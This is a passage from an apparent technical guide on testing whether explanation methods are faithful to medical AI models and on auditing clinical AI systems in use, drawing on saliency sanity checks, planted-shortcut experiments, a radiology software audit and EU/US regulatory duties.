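The difference between the machines disappears when the auditor compares patients in the same position. The label "portable machine" fits the cluster because most of those patients were lying down, but replacing the machines wouldn't reduce the errors. Two of the groups contain only 20 patients, so the auditor would need more cases to be confident of this.

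Something similar happened in the wrong-label experiment by Liu and colleagues. They had reversed labels on frontal images, but the most distinctive word was "portable". They count this as a successful explanation because portable machines take frontal images. But an auditor who didn't know about the reversed labels could easily have blamed the machines.

A different problem with the names that Mu and Chen report is that some may not describe the latent correctly. Their main results list latent 6730, which pushes predictions towards death, as a flare-up of chronic lung disease. The longer description in their appendix is a worsening of symptoms in general, and the sample passage mentions a fever and worsening pain. The appendix also includes a latent for a soft abdomen, a normal examination finding, that pushes predictions towards death more strongly than any latent in the main list. Someone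 who read only the main list would think the model's reasons were more medically sensible than they are.

Mu and Chen ran the naming procedure three times to check its consistency, but the same language model could make the same mistake each time, and no clinicians checked the names. Removing latent 6730 would show how it affects the predictions, even if its name is wrong. To find out what it represents, clinicians would have to read a wide range of passages that activate it, including some that activate it only weakly, and check whether it also responds to worsening symptoms in patients without lung disease.

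## Checking that the audit method itself works

An audit method's output can look medically sensible and still be wrong about the model. Nobody knows the model's true reasons, so an auditor can't compare the output with them. Instead, the auditor can build a model whose reasons are partly known, or damage a model in a known way, and see whether the method's output changes as it should.

### Planting a shortcut

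Nnamdi and colleagues built such a model to test Tree-of-Evidence. They added an artificial yes-or-no flag to the patients' data and retrained the predictor. The flag was 80% correlated with death in the training data (apparently meaning the two matched in 80% of cases) and unrelated to it in the test data.

With the ordinary model, the search found a set of evidence that gave sufficient confidence for 93% of patients. With the corrupted model, it succeeded for only 46% and needed 4.5 times as much evidence. The corrupted model's success rate was 55% for patients with the flag and 37% for those without it. Nnamdi and colleagues conclude that a difficult search is a reliable sign of spurious reasoning.

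The experiment supports only the weaker claim that a doctor who sees the search fail learns that something might be wrong, but not what. To show that the search finds shortcuts, the paper would have to report how often the search selected the flag, and it doesn't. The gap between 55% and 37% points to the flag only if the auditor already suspects it and splits the patients by it.

The search may also have worked poorly because the corrupted model was less confident in general. Retraining a third model with a flag that was random from the start would show how much of the difference came from the shortcut.

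Results also depend on the kind of shortcut. Zhou and Shah gave film reviews random labels, then edited the text so that only the planted words predicted the label. When they added one word such as "awful" or "brilliant", LIME, beam search and occlusion (leaving out each word in turn) always ranked it first. In another version they changed common words, for example turning every article into "a" for one label and "the" for the other. The same methods then placed only 40% to 63% of the planted words at the top of their rankings, compared with 27% for a random ranking. An auditor who plants one conspicuous shortcut therefore learns little about how the method handles subtle ones.

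*GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026) planted a shortcut that involves both an image and a question. The images are grids of coloured shapes, and a question might ask how many red circles are to the left of a blue pentagon. In one dataset, some red circles are in the wrong place, so a model has to work out the positions. In the other, every red circle is to the left of the pentagon, so a model can just count red circles. The researchers trained a model with the same architecture on each dataset. A faithful explanation should show that the pentagon and the word "left" matter to the first model but not to the second. Belsare and colleagues report that widely used explanation methods failed to tell the two models apart.

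High accuracy on the second dataset doesn't prove that a model took the shortcut, because a model that works out the positions also gets the right answers there. Anyone who copies this design should test the second model on the first dataset, where a model that ignores positions will count too many circles.

An auditor should also add a feature that the model does *not* use, as DeGrave and colleagues did with red dots on melanomas, to check whether the method wrongly reports that the model uses it.

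### Randomizing the model's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the output. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recalculated the heat map each time. A map that stays the same after every layer has been randomised can't be explaining what the network learned, because that was stored in the original weights.

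Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM gave almost the same maps throughout. Maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, changed as they should.

For integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, the correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost immediately. But the outline of a bird was still visible after several rounds of randomization, so someone judging by eye could easily have missed the change. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced maps that looked much like those of the methods that failed.

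In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. If a heat map for a CT scan stays the same when the model is retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

These tests can expose a bad method, but passing them doesn't prove that a method is good. A program that returned random noise would pass, because its maps would change every time.

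*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that whether a saliency method passes a sanity check depends on the data, which makes a failure less conclusive. When each image contained two objects and the network had learned to classify one of them, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the check.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomizes ten layers of an image model and measures the change in its explanation map as 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the old and new maps. This gives a change of 0.1 when the correlation is 0.9, but also when it is −0.9 and the map has almost reversed. If a map distinguishes evidence for an answer from evidence against it, the auditor should keep the sign of r.

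### Comparing heat maps with regions drawn by experts

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists. One group of radiologists outlined ten types of finding, and a separate group outlined them again to provide a human benchmark. GradCAM generally did best of the seven. On average, its overlap with the first group's outlines was about a quarter lower than the second group's, and its hit rate (the share of cases where the hottest point falls inside the outline) was nearly 30% lower. The gap in overlap was larger for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places.

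The classifier detected medical devices very well (AUROC 0.97), but the heat map's hottest point fell on the device in only about 36% of cases. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that such poor results could come from the model or from the heat map. If the model recognizes patients with devices by some other sign, a faithful map should highlight that sign, which would lower its score.

A map can also score well without being faithful to the model. Suppose a program ignores the model and always draws the average outline of an enlarged heart. That outline would overlap well with the radiologists' outlines, because hearts are always in about the same place. Agreement with an expert's region therefore measures only how plausible a map is.

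Researchers still use expert agreement to support heat maps. *MedicalPatchNet* scores its maps against the outlines that Saporta and colleagues published. For *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps and gave them an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 came from correct classifications, so the score doesn't cover the maps a doctor would see when the model is wrong.

### Heat maps from vision-language models

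Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, applied both kinds of test to vision-language models that answer questions about chest radiographs. They first compared each model's attention with boxes drawn by radiologists. For MedGemma-4B, the attention score for these boxes was 0.037. That score would have been hard to interpret without the control boxes, which the researchers had shifted or placed at random and which scored between 0.042 and 0.052.

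They then divided each image into a grid, usually of 256 patches, covered one patch at a time, and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer weakened. If attention faithfully explains the answer, covering the patches with the most attention should weaken that preference the most.

| Model | Correlation between attention and effect | Attention inside the radiologist's box | Effect inside the box |
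|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | −0.098 | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| MedGemma-4B, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 6.6% | 0.5% |

Qwen3-VL's attention would look the most reassuring to a radiologist, but covering the patches inside the box had little effect on its answers. LLaVA-RAD had the only positive correlation, but 99.1% of its answers were the same without the image, so the image had hardly any effect for its attention to match.

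All these correlations are weak, and on a second dataset the MedGemma versions had slightly positive ones, between 0.053 and 0.061. The best interpretation is that attention is almost unrelated to which patches matter, rather than consistently higher on the wrong ones.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested two ordinary radiograph classifiers as positive controls, to show that their tests can recognize a good heat map. They conclude that the classifiers pass and the vision-language models fail, but their results don't separate the two groups that clearly. One classifier, DenseNet, put 20.9% of its heat inside the radiologists' outlines and had a hit rate of 37.5%. Attention from a fine-tuned vision-language model, MedGemma, scored slightly higher on both measures, at 21.4% and 42.9%. Another test reveals the image piece by piece, starting with the parts the map ranks as most important. DenseNet's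 map beat a random order by 0.024, and the vision-language models differed from random by at most 0.024.

The published correlations from covering patches include no classifier, so they don't show how high a good heat map would score. They are still good evidence that attention is a poor guide to these models.

A model's attention is also a poor indicator of whether its answer is correct. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested three model families on 3,090 items and found almost no correlation between attention structure and correctness.

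### Inputs unlike the training data

A radiograph with a grey square on it looks like nothing the model saw in training, so a changed answer may be a reaction to the square. Hase and colleagues found the same problem with hidden words. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, discusses several remedies:

- Remove the highlighted features from the training images too, and retrain the model.
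- Fill the gap with values that resemble real images.
- In a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as patches, block attention to the hidden patches instead of painting over them.

Each of these has a drawback. A retrained model may learn to get the same information from elsewhere in the image. Filling the removed area with realistic content can restore the evidence, for example by extending a shadow from the surrounding lung. Blocking attention requires access to the model's internals.

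An auditor who has only the model's outputs can cover the relevant region with several fillings and compare each effect with that of covering a region of the same size elsewhere. Sadanandan and Behzadan did this with CheXagent, a chest radiograph model. On one dataset, covering the radiologist's box in grey weakened the model's answer by 0.568 more than covering a random region did. With blurring instead, the difference was 0.692, so the grey colour can't explain the result. On a second dataset, the difference with grey was only 0.038 and its confidence interval included zero, so the same model can pass this test on one hospital's images and fail it on another's.

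### Scores that a method can optimize

Some faithfulness scores favour a particular method by design. One is computed by removing each word in turn and checking whether the importance assigned to each word matches the change in the output. Zhou and Shah point out that occlusion *defines* importance as that change, so it gets a perfect score of 1.0, while LIME gets 0.53. This difference doesn't show which method is more faithful. For the same reason, auditors can't judge a heat map by covering patches one at a time if the map was made that way.

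Zhou and Shah nevertheless defend optimizing a score directly. They argue that if their beam search merely exploited the scores it optimized, it would do badly on related scores, and it mostly didn't. Removing words in the order the search ranked them changed the model's decision after 25.2% of the words on average, compared with 28.1% for LIME. The search's results also held up fairly well when they added noise to its rankings.

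But on one of the related scores, a random ranking got 0.599, higher than the best real method's 0.521. Zhou and Shah trace this to a flaw in the score. An auditor who hadn't included a random ranking might have reported 0.521 as a success.

Planted shortcuts are harder to exploit because the explanation method isn't given the right answer. But researchers can test only the shortcuts they know how to plant. The safest evaluation uses both a planted shortcut and at least one score that the method doesn't optimize.

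### Experts and judges that make mistakes

For atelectasis and consolidation, the heat maps in the study by Saporta and colleagues overlapped with the reference outlines more than the second group of radiologists' outlines did, probably because these findings have vague edges. Radiologists also disagreed about many of the boxes in the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues. An auditor should therefore report how well the experts agree with each other, and score the method against each expert separately. Tests that only change the input and watch the output avoid expert disagreement, except where an expert has to choose the region.

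Language models used as judges add their own errors to an audit. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), for example, uses Gemini 3 Pro to decide which concepts are relevant to a model's behaviour, and those decisions determine which explanations count as plausible.

If the auditor knows how often a judge is wrong, it is possible to correct for this. Let p be the true share of unsupported sentences, s the share of them that the judge catches, and e the share of supported sentences that it wrongly flags. The judge will then report

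observed share = s × p + e × (1 − p).

Suppose a judge catches 80% of unsupported sentences, about as many as GPT-4 did in the RadFlag study, and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. If 5% of a model's sentences are unsupported, the judge will report 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 13.5%. For a model with twice as many unsupported sentences, it will report 17%, which makes the two models look much more alike than they are. Solving the equation for p recovers the true shares:

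p = (observed share − e)/(s − e) = (0.135 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 5%.

The correction works only if s and e are right for the model under audit. A judge may be more lenient towards one model's writing style, so clinicians should check a random sample of the judge's decisions for each model.

### Statistics for an audit

Every test needs a control that should score zero, such as a random heat map or a model that always answers Yes. If the control scores well above zero, the test is measuring something other than what it was meant to measure.

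*UNMASK* (2026) uses a control to screen text classifiers for shortcuts, and the same calculation works for images. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model treats a chest drain as a sign of air around the lung. Among 100 radiographs that show a drain but no air, the model reports air in 30. Among 100 that show neither, it reports air in 12. Over both groups the rate is 21%, so the test statistic is

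z = (0.30 − 0.12)/√(0.21 × 0.79 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 3.1.

A difference this large would arise by chance about once in 1,000 tests if drains made no difference. But patients with drains may differ in other ways, so the auditor has to edit or cover the drain to show that it affects the answer. *UNMASK* likewise uses the screening to decide which cues to test with edited inputs.

Before seeing any results, the auditor should write down the main measure, the pass mark, what will fill the covered regions, and the number of cases. Otherwise the auditor could easily try several versions and report the most striking one.

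Testing many findings also produces false alarms. With ten independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. Sadanandan and Behzadan use the Holm correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.05/10, 0.05/9, 0.05/8 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. If the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.02 and 0.04, all five would count as significant without a correction, but only the first three pass Holm's test. With the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, four would count as significant. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for problems to investigate further, while Holm is better for supporting a claim that a particular problem exists.

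A test can be meaningless when a group has too few cases. In the study by Sadanandan and Behzadan, the best configuration of MedGemma passed at least one measure for eight of ten findings. The exceptions were air around the lung, with 8 cases, and lung lesions, with 1. The study's test swaps the real and control results within each case to see what chance would produce. With one case, only two arrangements are possible, so the p-value can't fall below 0.5 however good the heat map is. To detect a difference between error rates of 10% and 20% with 80% probability, an auditor needs about 200 cases in each group.

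Questions about the same patient are not independent cases. To calculate a confidence interval, the auditor can draw patients at random with replacement, keep all the questions about each patient together, and recalculate the result. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the result would vary with a different set of patients.

If a model passes all its tests, the auditor can still calculate how high its failure rate might be. With a true failure rate of p, the probability of no failures in 300 independent cases is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

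p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%.

Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer. The bound rises quickly when there is less independent evidence:

| Result | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| No failures in 300 independent cases | 1.0% |
| One failure in 300 independent cases | 1.6% |
| No failures in the 30 cases from portable machines | 9.5% |
| No failures in 300 questions about 60 patients, if each patient's answers all pass or all fail | 4.9% |

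The calculation also assumes that the auditor would notice every failure. If the auditor catches only 80% of them, the 1.0% in the first row becomes 0.99%/0.8, or about 1.2%. The bound applies only to patients like those in the sample, so 300 clean results from one hospital don't put a limit on the failure rate at another.

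## Auditing a system in clinical use

Before using a model, a hospital has to test it on its own patients. It also has to keep testing the model once it is in use, because the patients, the equipment and the model can all change.

### From purchase to silent running

*From Algorithm to Bedside* lists seven questions for clinicians to ask about an AI tool, starting with which decision it changes. If nobody can say what should happen differently when the output appears, the tool isn't ready for practice. Other questions cover whether the developers studied similar patients, what happens when the model is wrong, and who is accountable when it fails. For a multimodal model, the hospital should also ask what the model does when an input is missing. The contract should let the hospital run the model on altered inputs.

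The hospital then runs the model on its own past cases. Published results are a poor substitute because they can vary widely between groups of patients. For example, Qure.ai's program qER looks for bleeding inside the skull on head CT scans. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which qER detected about 97% of bleeds in patients from a Swedish stroke registry, 89% in rural India and 82% in another Indian group. A hospital that relied on the Swedish figure would expect the program to miss about 3 in every 100 bleeds, but it might miss 18.

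For a multimodal model, the auditor has to rebuild each past record as it stood when the doctor decided, leaving out any text written later.

In silent running, the model processes live cases, but clinicians don't see its outputs. This shows whether the inputs in the retrospective test resemble those the model receives in practice. Suppose 95% of radiographs in the retrospective test came with a written report, but only 40% do in silent running because radiologists haven't yet written the rest. The retrospective accuracy would then mostly reflect cases with a report, which are a minority of live cases. Silent running also shows what doctors decide without the model, which the hospital can no longer observe once doctors start seeing the outputs.

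An audit should last longer when the condition is rarer. A hospital that takes 50 chest radiographs a day, 8% of which show fluid around the lung, needs 25 days to collect 100 positive cases.

### An audit of brain-haemorrhage software

Medica, a British company whose radiologists read scans remotely for hospitals, has used qER since the end of 2020. When qER detects bleeding, it flags the scan in the radiologist's worklist and adds an image marking the suspected bleed. Medica audits the software periodically, and Pettet and colleagues reported one of these audits.

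An internal tool drew a simple random sample of 1,416 scans from 27,432 scans of adults at 44 hospitals between September 2023 and January 2024. Removing duplicates left 1,315 scans, one per patient. The researchers had aimed for about 1,400 scans because they expected 8% to show bleeding, which would give them enough bleeds to estimate the detection rate to within about 7 percentage points. Estimating it to within 3 points would have taken about 540 bleeds, or about 6,800 scans. They sampled only scans that qER had analysed successfully, so the results don't cover scans it failed to analyse.

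Thirty radiologists, five of them specialists in the brain and nervous system, audited qER's results. Each scan had one auditor, who had not written the original report. The auditor looked at the scan, then at the original report and qER's marked image, and recorded whether qER was right.

| | Auditor found bleeding | Auditor found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| qER flagged the scan | 96 | 69 | 165 |
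| qER did not flag it | 16 | 1,134 | 1,150 |
| Total | 112 | 1,203 | 1,315 |

qER flagged 85.7% of the scans with bleeding (95% confidence interval 77.8% to 91.6%), and 58.2% of its flags were right. At these rates, it would have missed about 330 bleeds and raised about 1,440 false alarms over all 27,432 scans.

Pettet and colleagues emphasize that qER agreed with the auditors on 93.5% of scans, but a program that never reported bleeding would have agreed on 91.5%. They also report two measures of agreement beyond chance, Gwet's AC1 (0.92) and Cohen's kappa (0.66), and prefer AC1 because kappa can mislead when a condition is rare. However, that program would score 0.91 on AC1 and 0 on kappa, so qER's AC1 of 0.92 is weak evidence that it is useful. The counts of missed bleeds and false alarms are much more informative.

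The reference standard was a single radiologist who could see qER's answer before giving a verdict. Pettet and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the results, and they report "agreement" instead of accuracy. If the auditor and qER both missed a faint bleed, the scan counted as a correct negative, so the true detection rate may be lower than reported. Four of the seven authors work for Qure.ai and the other three for Medica. In a stricter audit, auditors would record their own reading before seeing qER's output, and two auditors would read some of the scans.

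Nine of the 16 missed bleeds were in the space around the brain, and auditors described eight of those as small or tiny. Four were beneath the brain's outer lining and three in the brain tissue. Auditors rated none of the 16 as significant. They gave these reasons for the false alarms:

| Reason | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Patient movement | 21 |
| Tumours that look like fresh blood | 15 |
| Calcified structures | 14 |
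| Dense-looking veins | 10 |
| Other known reasons | 4 |
| Unknown | 5 |

These are the auditors' judgements, and nobody edited the scans to confirm them.

The audit also doesn't establish whether qER helped anyone. Auditors rated only two of its 96 correct flags as good catches of subtle bleeding. Pettet and colleagues didn't analyse the cases where an auditor disagreed with the original report, so they can't say how often radiologists missed a bleed despite a flag.

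The audit also could not detect a fault at one small hospital. Nineteen of the 44 hospitals together supplied about 10% of the scans, or roughly seven each. Bleeding appeared in 8.5% of scans, so most of those hospitals would have contributed at most one scan with a bleed.

qER takes only images, so the auditors didn't have to check whether a misleading note had overridden the scan. An audit of a multimodal system could use the same sampling, but it should also record which inputs reached the model and whether they agreed. Cases where the text and the image conflict need their own error rate, because they may be too rare to affect the average. The auditor should read the image before the text, to avoid being misled by the same note. Rerunning some of the sampled cases with another patient's image, or without the text, would show what the outputs depended on.

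### How many outputs to send for review

Reviewing a random sample of outputs measures the error rate but catches few errors in time to protect a patient. Abstention is better suited to protecting patients, because it sends outputs with weak support to a person before anyone acts on them. To identify these outputs, the hospital might use the model's confidence or, for generated text, a groundedness score.

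In the invented example below, a model produces 1,000 outputs a week, of which 60 are wrong. Each review takes five minutes, and reviewers recognize 80% of the wrong outputs they see.

| Outputs sent for review | Reviews | Wrong outputs among them | Errors caught | Extra minutes per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 0.60 | 50 | 18 | 14.4 | 17 |
| Score below 0.70 | 100 | 30 | 24.0 | 26 |
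| Score below 0.80 | 200 | 42 | 33.6 | 52 |
| Score below 0.90 | 400 | 51 | 40.8 | 139 |
| All | 1,000 | 60 | 48.0 | 417 |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 adds 100 reviews and catches about 10 more errors. Raising it to 0.90 adds another 200 reviews but catches only about 7 more. Whether the extra reviews are worthwhile depends on how much harm an error would do. A hospital might reasonably review every output that rules out a collapsed lung, whatever its score, but few that describe an old fracture.

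At a threshold of 0.80, 18 wrong outputs a week go out without review, and reviewers miss about 8 of the wrong outputs they see. The hospital therefore also needs to check a random sample of the 800 outputs that skip review. If it checks 40 of them a week, it will see about one wrong output a week, which is enough after a few months to estimate how many errors get past the threshold.

The score must also find more errors than random selection would. A random sample of 200 outputs would include 12 wrong ones, compared with 42 in the 200 selected by score. With a model like LLaVA-Med, which assigned very high confidence even to its wrong answers, the score might do little better than random selection. The hospital should choose the threshold on one set of cases and measure its performance on another.

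### When to repeat the audit, and what to do about errors

Some events should automatically trigger a new audit, including a new version of the model, a change to its prompt or document collection, a new scanner, a new template for clinical notes and any error that seriously harms a patient.

A hospital can also watch for gradual changes. qER flagged 12.5% of the scans in the audit. If that is its usual rate, the standard deviation for batches of 1,000 scans is

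√(0.125 × 0.875/1,000) = 1.05 percentage points.

Nearly all batches should therefore fall within three standard deviations, or between about 9.4% and 15.7%. Medica could check a batch about every five days, because qER processed roughly 220 eligible scans a day. A batch outside the range would be a reason to have radiologists review a sample.

The flag rate can stay the same while the software misses more bleeds and raises more false alarms, so tracking it doesn't replace regular expert review. For a multimodal model, the hospital should also track how often each input is missing and repeat the same set of image swaps after every update. If the swap premium falls from 30 points to 15, the new version uses the image less, even if its accuracy hasn't changed.

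When an audit finds an error, the affected patient's care comes first. At Medica, an auditor who disagrees with the original report raises a discrepancy for review. The hospital should then search its records for other patients in the same situation and decide whether to restrict, change or stop using the model.

Restrictions can also have drawbacks. Switching qER off for scans with patient movement might have removed up to 21 of the 69 false alarms, but it could also have removed one of qER's two good catches, which was on such a scan. qER's documentation already includes a warning that movement makes its results unreliable, so it might be better to show that warning beside the flag.

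### What to store about each decision

To investigate an error, an auditor needs to know what the model received and what the clinician saw. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* explains that logs of each use help to identify inputs that cause unwanted behaviour and to detect drift. Records of data versions and training runs help to trace how developers built the model. In *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, Alu and Oluwadare (2026) propose a tamper-evident log of inputs, retrieved evidence and inference steps, but they have not built a working system.

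For a multimodal model, the log should contain at least the following:

| Item | What to store | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The exact images, text and measurements, with their times, and a note of anything missing | The patient's record may have changed since |
| Model | Versions of the model and of the software that prepares its inputs; any thresholds | One product name can cover several versions |
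| Prompt | The full wording, including hidden instructions, and settings such as temperature | Different wording can change the answer |
| Retrieved sources | The passages themselves, with document versions and the time of the search | A guideline may have changed, or the search may have come after the decision |
| Output | Full text, probabilities, any abstention and what appeared on the screen | The clinician may have seen only part of the output |
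| Clinician's action | The decision, its time, any reason for overriding the model and, if possible, the clinician's view beforehand | Shows whether the output changed the decision |

In the British audit, Pettet and colleagues had only qER's yes-or-no results, not its probabilities, so they couldn't work out how many bleeds it would have caught with a lower threshold.

An auditor can't tell what an output depended on even from a complete log, because a retrieved guideline may not have affected the output and the model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produced it. To find out, the auditor has to rerun the case with altered inputs, and should also rerun the original case several times as a control. These reruns require the version of the model that produced the output, so a hospital that uses a vendor's hosted model should get a commitment from the vendor to keep old versions running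 for a set period.

Logs also record little about the people involved. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from breakdowns in how people and AI systems share the work, such as unclear roles or oversight that nobody exercises. Records of inputs, outputs and model versions don't capture these breakdowns. A doctor logged as accepting a draft report may have compared every sentence with the radiograph or just clicked a button. An error that nobody noticed looks the same in the log as a correct decision, so the auditor can't estimate the error rate by counting overrides.

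### Whether the evidence shown helps clinicians catch errors

Much of the research on this question measures trust instead. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies. Explanations increased trust in five, had no significant effect in three and could either raise or lower it in two. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias. Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that more trust helps patients only when the advice is right.

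One of the ten studies looked at wrong advice. Naiseh and colleagues gave 41 doctors and pharmacists chemotherapy recommendations with four kinds of explanation. Participants were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations didn't help them identify incorrect recommendations. In an earlier study by the same team, some clinicians skipped the explanations, and others used them only to confirm what they already thought.

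Studies of diagnostic accuracy give mixed results. In another study from the review, Gaube and colleagues showed 223 physicians X-rays with advice, either with or without marks explaining it. The marks improved accuracy among doctors in internal and emergency medicine (p = 0.042) but not significantly among radiologists (p = 0.12). The study's title attributes the benefit to *correct* advice, so the study does little to predict what happens when the advice is wrong.

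*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The heat map added 0.8 points, or about 7 of 875 readings, which wasn't statistically significant. The surgeons completed the three conditions in that order, so some of the gain seen with the AI's prediction could have come from practice or a second look.

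Doctors' average accuracy can rise even as they catch fewer of a model's errors. Suppose a model gives doctors correct advice on 90 cases and wrong advice on 10. Without explanations, they answer 85 of the 90 correctly and catch 6 of the 10 errors, for an accuracy of 91%. With explanations, they answer 89 of the 90 correctly but catch only 3 errors. Their accuracy rises to 92%, but they miss 7 errors instead of 4.

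A test of whether explanations help doctors catch errors therefore has to include wrong advice and report those cases separately. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, participants judged whether chest radiographs showed fluid around the lung, with 18 correct recommendations and 6 wrong ones. The title states the paper's main conclusion, but participants can look at the evidence and still miss the error. Every participant also saw the same recommendation for a given radiograph, so the six with wrong advice might have been harder to read. Giving half the participants correct advice about a radiograph and the other half wrong advice would separate the effect of the advice from the difficulty of the radiograph.

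Researchers can also make the explanation wrong while leaving the advice unchanged. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this in ten cases, shuffling the reasons given for recommended insulin doses without telling the clinicians. If shuffled reasons persuade clinicians as much as real ones do, the reasons aren't helping them judge the dose.

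An audit of a language model can also test how the format of its answers affects doctors' decisions. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* randomly assigned 101 physicians to receive no advice, a standard answer, a list of possible diagnoses or an answer with step-by-step reasoning. A hospital could run its own reader study with the same four groups, planting some wrong advice in past cases so that no current patient is at risk. It would need more than the trial's 23 to 30 physicians per group to detect modest differences in how many errors doctors catch.

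Changing how clinicians use the evidence might help more than giving them more of it. Naiseh and colleagues suggest showing clinicians alternatives that challenge their assumptions and requiring them to deliberately confirm a decision before it takes effect. These steps take time, though, and several participants in their study were already reluctant to use a tool that demanded so much mental effort.

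### Legal duties in the European Union and the United States

The EU's AI Act will treat most clinical AI systems as high-risk, according to Alu and Oluwadare. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires such systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the full text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the records must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring after sale, and to monitoring by the organization that uses the system. The article gives a minimum list of items only for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. It doesn't specifically require a medical system to record its prompt, its retrieved sources or the clinician's action, so a hospital that wants these recorded should require it in the contract.

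The same chapter of the Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, with the same start dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those dates in July. The chapter now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, confirms that the later date applies to AI covered by the medical device regulations.

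If a developer puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act's rules for such systems apply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private hospital that buys a model in 2027 could therefore use it for years without any duty under the Act to log the model's decisions.

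Medical devices could also be exempted from the Act's high-risk requirements before those requirements take effect. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes a European Commission proposal from December 2025 that would do this, while letting the Commission add specific rules later. The European Parliament's public health committee supports removing duplicate requirements, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee also wants medical institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. It wants some product updates to no longer trigger a full reassessment, but none of these proposals is law yet.

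In the United States, the main question is whether software counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The FDA issued this guidance in January to replace a 2022 version. A day later, it withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026).

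The exemption doesn't cover software intended to analyse medical images (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). A model that reads radiographs therefore can't qualify, however well it explains its answers, though a tool that works only from written notes might.

To qualify, software must also be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) gives the wording of this criterion, which concerns the software's purpose and doesn't require proof that the basis shown to the clinician produced the recommendation.
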